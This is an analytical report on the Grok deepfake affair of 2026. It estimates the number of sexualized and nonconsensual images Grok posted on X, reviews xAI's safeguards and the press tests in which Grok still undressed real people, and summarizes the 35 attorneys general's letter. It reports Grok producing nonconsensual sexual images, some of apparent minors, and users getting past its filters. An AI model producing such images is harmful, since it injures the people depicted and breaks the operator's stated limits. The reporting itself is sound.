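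The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million differ because the Times counted only women, while the CCDH counted everyone. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reported that almost two million of the CCDH's images showed women, which is close to the Times's figure. In Bouchaud's sample, Google's AI model Gemini classified 53 percent of images as showing people in minimal clothing, and 81 percent of those people were women, so about 43 percent of all the images showed women in minimal clothing. Three groups using different samples and different software thus found that about two images in five were sexualized images of women. An estimate of about two million such images on X during the surge is well supported, provided that "sexualized" includes bikinis.

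### How many were nonconsensual

None of these totals is a count of NCII. The CCDH examined neither the users' requests nor the original photographs, so it could not tell whether an image was an altered picture of a real woman or an invented one, whether the person had consented, or whether the original already showed a swimsuit. Some users asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk did. The evidence that most of the images were nonconsensual is indirect. People usually prompted Grok under other people's posts, and reporters who read the requests kept finding photographs of strangers. There were therefore probably at least hundreds of thousands of nonconsensual images, but nobody has measured their share for the weeks of the surge.

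An academic study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), did measure it for a later period. The study collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and analyzed 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. It counted a conversation only if the user explicitly requested an intimate image of a real person and Grok produced a picture that complied. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of those analyzed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

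The difference between this 3 percent and the CCDH's 65 percent does not show that the January figures were inflated, or that xAI had solved 95 percent of the problem. X had restricted the account by the time of the later study, and the mix of uses had changed. Images appeared in only 2.5 percent of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected, whereas at least a quarter of the posts mentioning @Grok in Bouchaud's sample had asked for one. The later study also excluded most of what the CCDH would have counted automatically, such as a swimsuit picture of an invented person. It had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared, and those may have been worse than average.

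The study's reviewer rejected 42 percent of what the AI model had flagged. The January classifiers probably did better, because recognizing underwear is much easier than deciding whether a picture shows a real person who did not consent, but the rejection rate is still a reason to prefer the estimates that people checked by hand. Fontana and colleagues also found that, of the 839 users who obtained nonconsensual images, 170 did so more than once and accounted for 56 percent of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth. If January was similar, suspending repeat offenders would have helped considerably, but most of the people involved would have been one-time users whom no ban could have stopped in advance.

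### Grok's website and app

All these counts cover what Grok posted on X, because outsiders could not sample what people made privately on its website or in its app. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* describes a cache of about 1,200 shared links, archived since August 2025. Bouchaud reviewed the roughly 800 that still contained a picture or video. The material was far more explicit than Grok's posts on X, with full nudity, sexual acts, and sometimes extreme violence. Some videos showed real celebrities. Bouchaud judged that almost 10 percent of the items, some of them photorealistic, sexualized people who looked very young.

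These proportions cannot be applied to the website as a whole. The collection includes only links that someone chose to share and someone else archived, and people who share links on a pornography forum are not typical users. WIRED called it a "tiny snapshot" of how people had used Grok. The collection does show that xAI's filters on the website allowed full nudity and sex acts, while @Grok on X mostly produced nothing more explicit than transparent clothing. Counts made on X therefore leave out the most explicit part of Grok's output, and nobody outside the company knows how large that part was.

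### How many showed children

The CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualized images of children, one every 41 seconds, became one of the most quoted figures of the affair. It was extrapolated from 101 such images in a sample where each picture represented about 231 on X. Because the count is so small, chance affects this estimate more than it affects the larger total. For a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 19,000 to 28,000.

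Errors in judging age could matter more. The CCDH counted people who were "clearly under the age of 18", and South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the sample was "manually reviewed". Some cases left little doubt, such as a schoolgirl's selfie that a user had turned into a bikini picture, or images of four child actors. But the sample also contained almost 12,900 sexualized images of people whom the CCDH took for adults. If reviewers had mistaken one adult in 200 for a child, that would have added about 65 images, well over half of the 101. Reviewers could equally have mistaken children for adults, since the "clearly" standard would leave out a 16-year-old who looked 20, and half the women in Bouchaud's sample looked younger than about 22.

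Bouchaud's figures for children are lower. Gemini classified 2 percent of the 20,000 images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. News reports often treated all of these images as sexual, and AI Forensics later added a note that the people were "not necessarily in minimal attire". Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, mostly bikinis or transparent garments. A few of the children in the images appeared to be under five.

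Bouchaud's 30 in 20,000 is 0.15 percent, less than a third of the CCDH's 0.5 percent. Applied to 4.6 million images, that rate would give about 7,000, with sampling error putting the range at roughly 5,000 to 10,000, so chance cannot explain the difference from the CCDH's 23,000. Bouchaud's sample ended on 1 January, before most of the surge, and may have missed pictures that users or X had already deleted. The CCDH counted boys as well as girls, and sexual poses as well as clothing. On this evidence, it is safe to say that Grok posted thousands of sexualized pictures of apparent children on X in those 11 days. The CCDH's figure is plausible but could be too high by a factor of three.

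The CCDH's figure for sexualized images of children is also not a count of CSAM in the legal sense. Its researchers took steps to avoid viewing such material, and their definition includes any child in a swimsuit, however innocent the picture. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, told WIRED that some of the Grok images of young people it had received did not meet Australia's definition of child sexual exploitation material. X's own rules could have been stricter than the law, but X was slow to remove even the images that researchers had identified. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on the site, Engadget reported, and some that X had taken down still opened at their direct web addresses.

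## What xAI changed from January 2026 and what tests found

By the time the attorneys general wrote on 23 January, xAI and X had announced a paywall and a block on revealing pictures of real people, but neither covered every way of using Grok. A user could tag the @Grok account in a public thread, open a private Grok tab inside X, click the "Edit Image" button on somebody's picture, or go to the separate Grok app or website. xAI changed the rules for each of these at different times, so one reporter could find a request blocked on the same day that another got a nude picture.

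### The paywall of 9 January

On Friday 9 January, @Grok began telling people who asked for a picture that they needed a paid subscription. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that X had previously offered the feature free, with daily limits, and that the standalone app still worked without a subscription. The companies later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they made the change on 8 January.

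The Verge tested the other routes with free accounts. Grok edited or generated a variety of pictures on its website, in its app and in the X tab, including one of a fully undressed person. The "Edit Image" button still appeared on every picture on X's desktop site, and the mobile apps offered the same tool. Free users had therefore lost only image generation in Grok's public replies, and could still make a picture elsewhere and post it on X themselves.

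A paywall doesn't determine which pictures Grok will make, though it has some value as a safeguard because paying users are easier to identify and lose something if X closes their accounts. AI Forensics found that verified users, who mostly pay for their status, made 22 percent of @Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. In its view, X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

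xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it did more than this on 8 January, and that from that day it also stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. X announced no such block until six days later.

### The block announced on 14 January

X's Safety account announced that, worldwide, the @Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. In places where such pictures are illegal, X would also stop everyone from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing. TechSpot reported that this geoblock applied to the @Grok account and the Grok tab on X.

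X did not list the places. Britain was one of them, and TechSpot reported that users there got a message that Grok could not generate that kind of image. The position in the United States was much less clear, because federal law may not cover a bikini picture of an adult. An American using the private Grok tab may have faced no announced block.

The companies' claims about Grok's standalone app and website are the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Dupré, 2026) describes the geoblock as a promise by both X and xAI, so it would presumably cover xAI's own products. xAI made a stronger claim to the Canadian commissioner, saying that on 14 January it gave the Grok tab, the app and the website the same protections as @Grok, for all users. But according to Dupré's timeline, WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge all reported on 15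 January that the app and website still produced photorealistic nude images of real people, including in Britain. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* did report signs of new safeguards on X itself. If xAI switched on a filter everywhere on 14 January, it did not work well outside X.

Part of the difficulty was that xAI still wanted Grok to generate some nudity. Musk wrote on 14 January that, with the adult setting on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, to about the standard of an R-rated film, and that this would vary by country. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces the post. A generator that follows this rule has to distinguish real people from imaginary ones. xAI could have avoided most of the problem by treating every uploaded photograph as a picture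 of a real person, roughly as the app's spicy mode had done in August 2025. Also on 14 January, Musk publicly invited X users to try to break Grok's image moderation.

The table shows what each route allowed on 23 January, as far as tests from the surrounding days can establish it.

| Route | Open to free accounts? | Announced limit on revealing pictures of real people | Did it still make them? |
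|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account on X | No, since 9 January | Edits blocked worldwide; new images blocked where illegal | Yes, but far fewer |
| Grok tab on X | Yes on 9 January | New images blocked where illegal | Probably, from a test on 26 January |
| "Edit Image" button on X | Yes on 9 January | None of its own; it opened the Grok website | Yes on 9 January; later as the website |
| Grok app | Yes | Geoblock promised | Yes, on 15 and 26 January |
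| Grok website | Yes | Geoblock promised | Yes, on 15 January |

The companies also made changes that users could not see. xAI refined its classifiers, the programs that label a request or a picture as allowed or forbidden. X gave its safety staff stricter guidelines on 16 and 22 January, and said it had suspended users who broke the rules repeatedly or seriously and reported some to the police. The Canadian commissioner objected mainly to the timing. X said it had started its crisis protocol on 28 December, but the first technical restrictions came more than ten days later, and Grok made most of the pictures in between.

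### Changes from March to November

In March xAI extended the paywall to its own products by closing the Imagine tab of the Grok app and website to people without a subscription. According to the Canadian findings, non-subscribers could still make pictures in the Chat tab, up to a limit set by xAI.

This second paywall also made Grok harder to check. In January, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, had reported criminal imagery that users said came from Grok. By April, it did not know what Grok's users were making because its analysts could not search behind the paywalls, according to NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*.

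Before the Canadian commissioner published the findings in June, xAI said it had also improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and of pictures showing minors. It said it had begun searching social media for Grok images that broke its rules and was testing a system that would consider the context of a request. The commissioner had recommended that xAI suspend Grok Imagine until it could prove that its safeguards worked. xAI and X refused, saying a suspension was not warranted, but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics. The commissioner called the new safeguards encouraging but concluded that the companies had not shown they were effective, noting that the companies had described what the measures "will improve" and aim to do.

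X Safety gave the latest public account on 23 November, the day Virginia and Oregon sued over safety assurances they allege were misleading. X said that people had deliberately bypassed Grok's safeguards and that the company had since tightened them. According to Popular AI's summary, the statement prohibits sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent.

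That is a narrower promise than the one of 14 January, which covered revealing clothing. X had already moved in this direction in April, when it said it prohibited "non-consensual explicit deepfakes" and the use of its tools to undress real people. A picture of an actress in a towel would clearly have broken the January promise, but it may not break the later ones, depending on what X means by "explicit" and "undress".

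### How far the volume fell

On X, the number of sexualized images fell steeply, and the paywall seems to have caused much of the drop. Oh's hourly count fell from more than 7,700 on 7 January to about 1,500 just after the paywall. Verified users had been making 22 percent of the images, which would be about 1,700 of the 7,700. If free and verified users asked for similar pictures, excluding free users would by itself have produced nearly the whole drop, so the filter that xAI dates to 8 January cannot have had much effect in its first days.

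By 13 and 14 January the share of @Grok images showing people in minimal clothing had also fallen, from about half to under 10 percent. A paywall reduces the number of images but would not obviously change what they show, so this drop is good evidence that a filter was working on @Grok by then, slightly before X announced one. If verified users kept making about as many images as before, the two changes together cut the number of sexualized images on the account by roughly 95 percent. This estimate is rough because some free users may have subscribed to keep making images.

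X itself reported a smaller reduction, telling the Canadian commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner could not tell what total had been halved. The reduction may be smaller because X counted only pictures that broke its rules, which would leave out many bikini pictures, or because it compared different dates. If X was counting violations over the same weeks, then the filters removed the milder pictures much more effectively than the worse ones.

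xAI gave the commissioner no figures at all for the app and website, and said it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images made there. Outsiders can't count them either. Some people whom X turned away may simply have moved to these products, in which case the fall on X overstates the fall in Grok's total output.

NBC News agreed in April that the number of sexualized deepfakes on X appeared to have decreased significantly since January. Oh told its reporters that Grok was still the world's largest generator of nonconsensual synthetic nudity and probably made more than all other nudify tools combined. Oh gave no new count, but the claim is compatible with a very large drop. A 95 percent drop from 7,700 images an hour would still leave 385, compared with the 79 an hour that Oh had counted for the five leading deepfake sites.

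### What Grok would still make

The largest published test after the January changes found that Grok could still make such pictures, even if it was making fewer of them. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and said the people shown had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts, or 82 percent. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it the pictures would be used to degrade the person.

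Reuters sought comment from the companies and five days later ran a second round, on 27 and 28 January. Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67 percent. The reporters could not determine whether xAI had changed anything in between, and the companies did not say. Even if Grok had not changed, samples this small would differ by that much by chance about one time in ten, so the second round is weak evidence of improvement.

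When Grok failed to produce what the reporters wanted, it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no response or a generic error, or made pictures of different people who seemed to be invented. Reuters put identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them declined every time. AI companies were therefore already able to filter requests like these in January 2026.

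The Reuters percentages do not measure how often an ordinary user would have succeeded. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which Grok might have refused more often. Six of the nine reporters were men, and Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) suggests that xAI had concentrated on pictures of women. If so, a test with more women might have found a lower rate. Reuters published no breakdown by sex, country or route, but it described one London reporter who obtained sexualized pictures of a male colleague despite the geoblock that X had announced for Britain.

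CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* tested more directly, on 26 January, whether Grok's behaviour depended on location. Its journalists asked Grok for pictures of a colleague who had agreed to take part, working from Britain and through connections that appeared to come from Belgium and the United States. Grok put the colleague in a transparent bikini, both in the free app and through the tool that X offered to verified users. In Britain, the result on X contradicted the company's promise. CBS did not say how many attempts it made, so its test shows that the safeguards could fail in all three places but not how often.

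Grok told CBS that it did not recognize the person in the photograph and was treating the edit as fiction. That reply proves little about its filters, but a system that allows sexual images of imaginary people and must infer who is real would be likely to make this error. Such a system would also protect celebrities more than private individuals, who seem to have been most of the targets.

Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok in mid-January and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Much of that may have been adult fiction, which xAI allowed, and the sample does not represent all of Grok's users. But it also contained deepfakes of politicians and pictures of people who appeared to be minors. On 19 January the group was still finding suspected minors in Grok Imagine's output, and it passed the material to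 French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization that reports child abuse imagery.

Later evidence from X suggests that Grok's filter blocked some requests for sexualized images but missed others. NBC News found dozens of sexualized images and videos of real women, many of them pop stars or actresses, that users had posted there in the month before its April report. The women wore revealing or skintight clothes. None was naked, and none appeared to be a minor. Grok refused or ignored many of the public requests that the reporters saw. X responded by listing safeguards that included prompt filters, continuous monitoring of public use, real-time analysis of evasion attempts and frequent model updates.

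NBC's "dozens" is a minimum, because its reporters relied on X's search function, which they said made it difficult to find every example. Fontana and colleagues, using a definition broader than nudity, confirmed 1,526 cases from February and March. The account that X had promised to block worldwide was therefore still making such pictures regularly two months later.

There is less evidence for the second half of the year. Virginia says its investigators got inconsistent results when they tried Grok shortly before the state sued in November, according to Popular AI. That would fit the earlier tests, in which the same kind of request sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded.

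### Whether old images stayed online

Blocking new images does not remove existing ones. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they began "sweeps" for forbidden content on 28 December and ran more in early January, but many of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X in mid-January.

By 6 March, X had taken down 126 posts that it identified as CSAM or NCII after reports from users in Canada, the only removal total in the Canadian findings. This total is not directly comparable with the 1.8 million sexualized images of women that Conger and colleagues estimated worldwide, because it covers reports from only one country and many of the 1.8 million would not meet a legal definition. But it is small for a country where X had about 8.8 million daily users. It suggests that victims seldom reported the pictures, that X seldom agreed with them, or that X's sweeps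 had already found most of the material, though the findings do not establish which.

In April, NBC News asked xAI about pictures that users could find on X with an ordinary search. xAI replied on a Monday that it wanted to review what the reporters had found. By Tuesday most of the posts were gone, some replaced by a notice that they had violated X's rules.

WIRED conducted a similar investigation of the Grok website in June. It reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations and found that dozens led to sexualized images or videos, including some made without the consent of the person shown, according to Social Media Today. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, dated 12 June, describes photorealistic material featuring celebrities and says that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. The working links prove that xAI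 was hosting the material in June, but Grok may have made it before the January changes, so the findings are stronger evidence about removal than about the filters.

The Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal rule had been in force for more than three weeks by then. Even if the rule covers the Grok website, it applies only when somebody asks for removal. Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American organization that campaigns against sexual violence, told NBC News that the people in such images "don't necessarily find out" about them.

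## The letter of 23 January 2026: who signed it and what it demanded

On 5 January, 18 days before the letter, the Consumer Federation of America asked the authorities for the second time to act against xAI. Its first request, in August, concerned an app that had some obstacles to using real photographs, while the new one concerned @Grok's public replies, which had none. The group accused xAI of breaking the laws on CSAM and NCII by creating and distributing the images, and of violating statutes on privacy and on unfair and deceptive practices. It blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company", said those individuals must be held accountable, and urged the authorities to open public investigations immediately.

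The attorneys general came to agree that xAI's design choices were at fault. But their letter was a milder step than the group had requested in its appeal, and the announcements by two of the leading offices, North Carolina's and Pennsylvania's, do not mention that appeal. Eight US senators had also written to X and other AI companies on 13 January about nonconsensual "bikini" and "non-nude" images, according to the National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026).

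### The AI task force and the meeting with xAI

Two of the four attorneys general who led the letter, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah, had launched a bipartisan AI task force on 13 November 2025, with OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025) lists its purposes as identifying new problems early, developing basic safeguards that AI companies should follow, and giving the states a standing forum to coordinate their responses. *AI Task Force*, a page by the Attorney General Alliance, which helps run the task force, describes a "collaborative platform", and each attorney general keeps the power to investigate and sue.

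The task force first met on 14 January, the day X announced its block on revealing edits. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that both chairs named deepfake pornography as a priority. Brown said that attorneys general can often act faster than legislatures and may sometimes need to sue. Nine days later, the attorneys general sent the letter in their own names, not the task force's.

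xAI could have found this arrangement awkward, since two of its competitors were partners in a project whose chairs were now leading the complaint against it. No report connects either company with the letter, though, and its allegations closely follow what journalists and researchers had already published.

Some of the attorneys general met xAI before they wrote the letter. Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania took part in the meeting and co-authored the letter, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI*. PhillyVoice's *Pa., N.J. attorneys general join push to halt nonconsensual sexual deepfakes* (2026) places the meeting only days before the letter. xAI had already told them what it was doing to prevent and remove the images and to report offenders to the police. In the letter, the attorneys general thanked the company for meeting them but told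 it to do more. Sunday was "encouraged" by xAI's willingness to talk and hoped the discussions would continue.

### The 35 signatories

The attorneys general of 31 states signed the letter, along with those of the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. Two Democrats, Jackson and William Tong of Connecticut, and two Republicans, Sunday and Brown, led the group. Tong was the new president of the National Association of Attorneys General. The table groups the states by the attorney general's party, or by the governor's party where the attorney general is appointed.

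| | Democratic | Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Arizona, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, North Carolina, Oregon, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia, Washington, Wisconsin | Idaho, Kansas, Kentucky, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Utah, Wyoming |
| Did not sign | California, Massachusetts | Alabama, Alaska, Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Ohio, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, West Virginia |

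The letter was bipartisan, but 21 of the 23 Democratic states signed it, compared with ten of the 27 Republican ones. The three most populous states, California, Texas and Florida, were among those that did not sign, so the signatories represented only about half of the country's population. California had already opened its own investigation, so a missing signature does not show that an office was indifferent.

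Some accounts give totals other than 35. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026) counts 33 attorneys general and omits Delaware and South Dakota, perhaps because they joined after Maryland had drafted its announcement. Social Media Today gave the total as 37. The list in the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026) has 35 names and matches those that North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin published. Several offices announced the letter only on Monday 26 January, which some news reports give as its date.

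### What the attorneys general alleged

The attorneys general began by expressing concern about AI-made nonconsensual intimate imagery of real people, including children, "wherever it is made or found". They acknowledged that other AI platforms could be abused too, but thought Grok deserved special attention because xAI had both promoted such images and made them easy to produce. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* quotes their statement that people were using the images to harass "public figures and ordinary social media users alike".

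Their gravest allegations concerned children. They wrote that Grok had altered pictures of children to show them in minimal clothing and sexual situations, and they referred to photorealistic images of "very young" people engaged in sexual activity. AI Forensics had found similar images among a small set of archived links from Grok's website. According to Kelley Drye, the letter also cited reports that Grok had produced thousands of images of children "in minimal attire". That figure is consistent with the better estimates for X.

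The states relied on outside sources rather than an investigation of their own. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) used the New York Times count of Grok's images, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) used Genevieve Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour. The District of Columbia's announcement mentions "tens of thousands" of images, far fewer than either source implies. The offices shared much of their text, but Wisconsin edited its version to be more cautious. Where other offices stated claims as fact, the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) attributes them to "media reports" or calls them "alleged".

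The legal claims were also cautious. In their common summary, the offices said Grok's output "may violate" state and federal civil and criminal laws on nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* (2026), which follows New York's announcement, paraphrases the letter more broadly, saying that various laws forbid the *creation* of nonconsensual intimate images. For images of adults, that goes further than federal criminal law, which prohibits publishing them or threatening to publish them. State laws differ on whether creating them is illegal.

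Several offices pointed to their own statutes. Maryland's release cites sections of the state's criminal code on nonconsensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material. Michigan makes disseminating pornographic deepfakes a crime and also allows lawsuits over it. Because its law covers dissemination, it would fit the pictures that @Grok posted in public threads better than those that users made in the app and kept. Illinois prohibits using AI to make child pornography that involves real children or is obscene. Citing these laws does not settle whether xAI, the user or both had broken them.

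These announcements do not mention consumer protection law, the usual basis for an attorney general's suit, although the Consumer Federation of America had invoked it on 5 January. The closest thing to a general legal principle in the letter is the statement that xAI, because it was investing "tens of billions of dollars" in powerful AI tools, had an obligation to comply with the law and to devote enough attention and resources to avoiding harm. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children* (2026) quotes this passage. It is a rebuttal in advance to any claim that better safeguards would have cost too much, but it does not identify a law that requires a particular level of spending.

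### Why xAI's changes did not satisfy them

The attorneys general acknowledged that xAI had acted, and said in their announcements that its measures "appear to have reduced" the number of images. But they still had three objections.

In a passage quoted by CNHI, an American newspaper group, the attorneys general repeated X's promise that @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but added that "these efforts may not have completely solved the issues". Journalists' tests of Grok's app and website the week before supported this doubt.

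The attorneys general also wanted assurances that the safeguards would be, in their offices' shared wording, "effective, durable, and consistently enforced". A company can loosen a filter as quickly as it tightens one, and outsiders may not notice until sexual images reappear. Grok's refusals after bad publicity in May 2025 had not stopped users from making such images.

The second objection was that X had not acted on users' requests to take down nonconsensual pictures. The attorneys general urged xAI to honor these requests voluntarily before May, when the Take It Down Act would require removal within 48 hours. Only the Federal Trade Commission would be able to enforce that requirement. This was probably the letter's most urgent point for people whose pictures were already circulating, because a better filter on Grok would not remove those pictures.

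The third was about responsibility for harm already done. xAI had built these tools and let them "run rampant for a time", the attorneys general wrote, so "you must do more than disable their use." On this view, even a perfect fix to the product would not be enough, and xAI also had to find the images and deal with the people who had requested them. Three of the four main demands follow from that position or from the doubts about X's handling of complaints, and the other concerns only what Grok could generate.

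### Ending the production of such images

The attorneys general asked xAI to ensure that Grok could no longer produce NCII or CSAM. According to Caribbean Life, the request expressly covered pictures of people in bikinis, underwear or revealing clothing, and in suggestive poses. This is much wider than the federal definition of an intimate image, and also wider than X's promise of 14 January. X had not mentioned poses, and the worldwide part of its promise covered only edits by the @Grok account.

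The attorneys general added that the new safeguards must "actually mitigate" production throughout X and the Grok platform, and not "merely place NCII creation behind a paywall". This request, which the National Association of Attorneys General quotes in an August 2026 article, is worded less strictly than the main demand. If xAI cut the number of images by 95 percent, it would have mitigated production, but Grok could still make them.

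Full compliance would have been difficult, mainly because software cannot determine from a photograph whether the person in it has consented. The safest rule would be to refuse to undress or sexualize anybody in an existing photograph, whoever supplied it and however they were using Grok. Some people would lose the ability to edit pictures of themselves in this way, but there seem to be few of them, judging by the later study by Fontana and colleagues.

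Pictures made from a written description are another problem, because no photograph shows that a real person is involved. An image model is unlikely to be able to reproduce a private person's face, but it may be able to reproduce a celebrity's. xAI would have to screen requests for names and compare finished pictures with the faces of well-known people, or else stop making sexual images of any adult who looks real. The attorneys general did not ask for that broader ban, and their demand leaves room for sexual images of imaginary adults. To block sexual images of children, the system would have to estimate age from appearance and refuse whenever the age was in doubt. xAI's published instructions to Grok leaned toward allowing images in doubtful cases.

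Suggestive poses may be the hardest part of the demand to build into a filter. A classifier can be trained to recognize underwear fairly reliably, but the same pose can be innocent in a picture of a gymnast and degrading in an altered picture of a schoolteacher. The filter would need to compare the original image with the edited one to determine what the edit added.

Even a filter that stopped 99 percent of the 6,700 sexualized images an hour that Oh measured in early January would let through 67 an hour. The five leading deepfake sites together were adding about 79 an hour. Demand would presumably fall once most requests failed, so the real number should be lower, but not zero. Read literally, "no longer capable" would require xAI to retrain the model so that it could not produce such images, or to stop offering edits to photographs of people. A more reasonable reading is that xAI had to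 make failures rare and correct them quickly, though the attorneys general did not say how rare would be enough.

### Removing images and acting against users

The attorneys general also asked xAI to "eliminate such content that has already been produced". The company was unusually well placed to do this for the pictures @Grok had posted on X, because they all came from its own account. X could list every picture and run a classifier over them, as outside researchers had done with samples, and human reviewers could then check the doubtful cases. With 4.4 million images from the nine-day surge alone, this would have been a large job, though not unreasonable for a company of xAI's means.

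Copies that users had saved and posted again would be harder to find. Platforms look for known images with hash-matching, in which software reduces each picture to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with a list. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's article, a cryptographic hash fails if a single pixel has changed. Perceptual hashing, the method behind Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can match resized or slightly edited copies but produces slightly more false matches. It is usually weak against AI images because each one is new and therefore not on any list. xAI could largely avoid this problem by fingerprinting every picture as Grok made it, so that X could recognize copies later.

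That would still leave the pictures in private accounts and on Grok's website, and copies on other people's phones and other services. xAI could search its own systems, but it could not recall files that people had downloaded, and at most it could share digital fingerprints with other platforms. It also could not simply erase suspected CSAM, because federal law requires online services to report it to a national clearinghouse, the CyberTipline, and to keep the data for investigators. In those cases, eliminating a picture would mean taking it out of circulation and preserving the evidence under restricted access.

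The letter demanded that xAI suspend users who had created such images and report them to the authorities. Requests made to @Grok came from named accounts, and xAI's logs should have identified most of the people who used the app. Deciding whom to punish was harder. The demand to "suspend users that have created these materials" covers anyone who had obtained a nonconsensual bikini picture, whereas X had promised on 3 January to act against people who made *illegal* content. The District of Columbia's office, one of the signatories, also refers in its summary to users who generated "illegal content", so the signatories did not all describe the demand in the same way.

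According to Kelley Drye, the attorneys general asked for such users to be reported to the authorities "where appropriate", which could hardly mean every one of them. Suspected CSAM clearly qualifies. But a picture of an adult in an opaque bikini may involve no offense for the police to investigate, and suspending the user might be the only sanction available.

### Letting people keep Grok away from their posts

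The last main demand was for a setting that let X's users control whether Grok could edit their content. At a minimum, according to the letter as quoted by Social Media Today, the attorneys general wanted users to have an easy way to stop @Grok from answering their posts and from altering their pictures at somebody else's request. This went beyond intimate images, because it would let users refuse all edits, including harmless ones, and all replies from the chatbot.

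This demand was also the easiest to carry out. X could store a yes-or-no preference for each account and have @Grok check it before replying. Full protection would require the same check for the "Edit Image" button and the Grok tab. The letter's minimum mentions only the @Grok account, which had caused most of the public harm but was just one of the routes to the image generator.

Such a setting would protect the person who posted a photograph, but other people often appear in it too. Someone who appears in a friend's post, or who has no X account, would have no setting to turn off, and many children are in that position. If Grok is allowed by default, which the letter's minimum would permit, people who have never heard of the setting remain exposed. Blocking Grok by default would protect them but make the editing tool much less useful to X.

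An outsider could verify this demand in a few minutes by switching the setting on and trying to edit a post. The other demands have no comparable test. Digital Policy Alert's *35 State Attorneys General sent letter to xAI regarding nonconsensual intimate images* (2026) lists no request for statistics, internal test results or an outside audit, which the attorneys general would have needed to judge whether production had ended. The Canadian commissioner, by contrast, later obtained a promise of annual audits and quarterly figures.

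### How firmly the letter was worded

The letter was more courteous than most of the press releases, which say that the attorneys general were "demanding" action. In the letter, the attorneys general "strongly urge" xAI to be a leader in addressing the harm, and they end with requests for information that Kelley Drye describes as part of a continuing dialogue. On the four points, even the releases say only that xAI must "share how it intends to" carry them out. Formally, the attorneys general asked for a plan, but the substance of the letter was their views on what the plan should contain.

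The letter was forceful in places. The attorneys general called on xAI to "immediately take all available additional steps" to protect people, and they used "must" in the sentence about doing more than disabling the tools. Kelley Drye is right that they did not accuse xAI of designing the platform for malicious purposes, but this description is a little generous to the company, because they wrote that xAI had "purposefully" built models for explicit content and that Grok "seemed to be actually encouraging this behavior by design".

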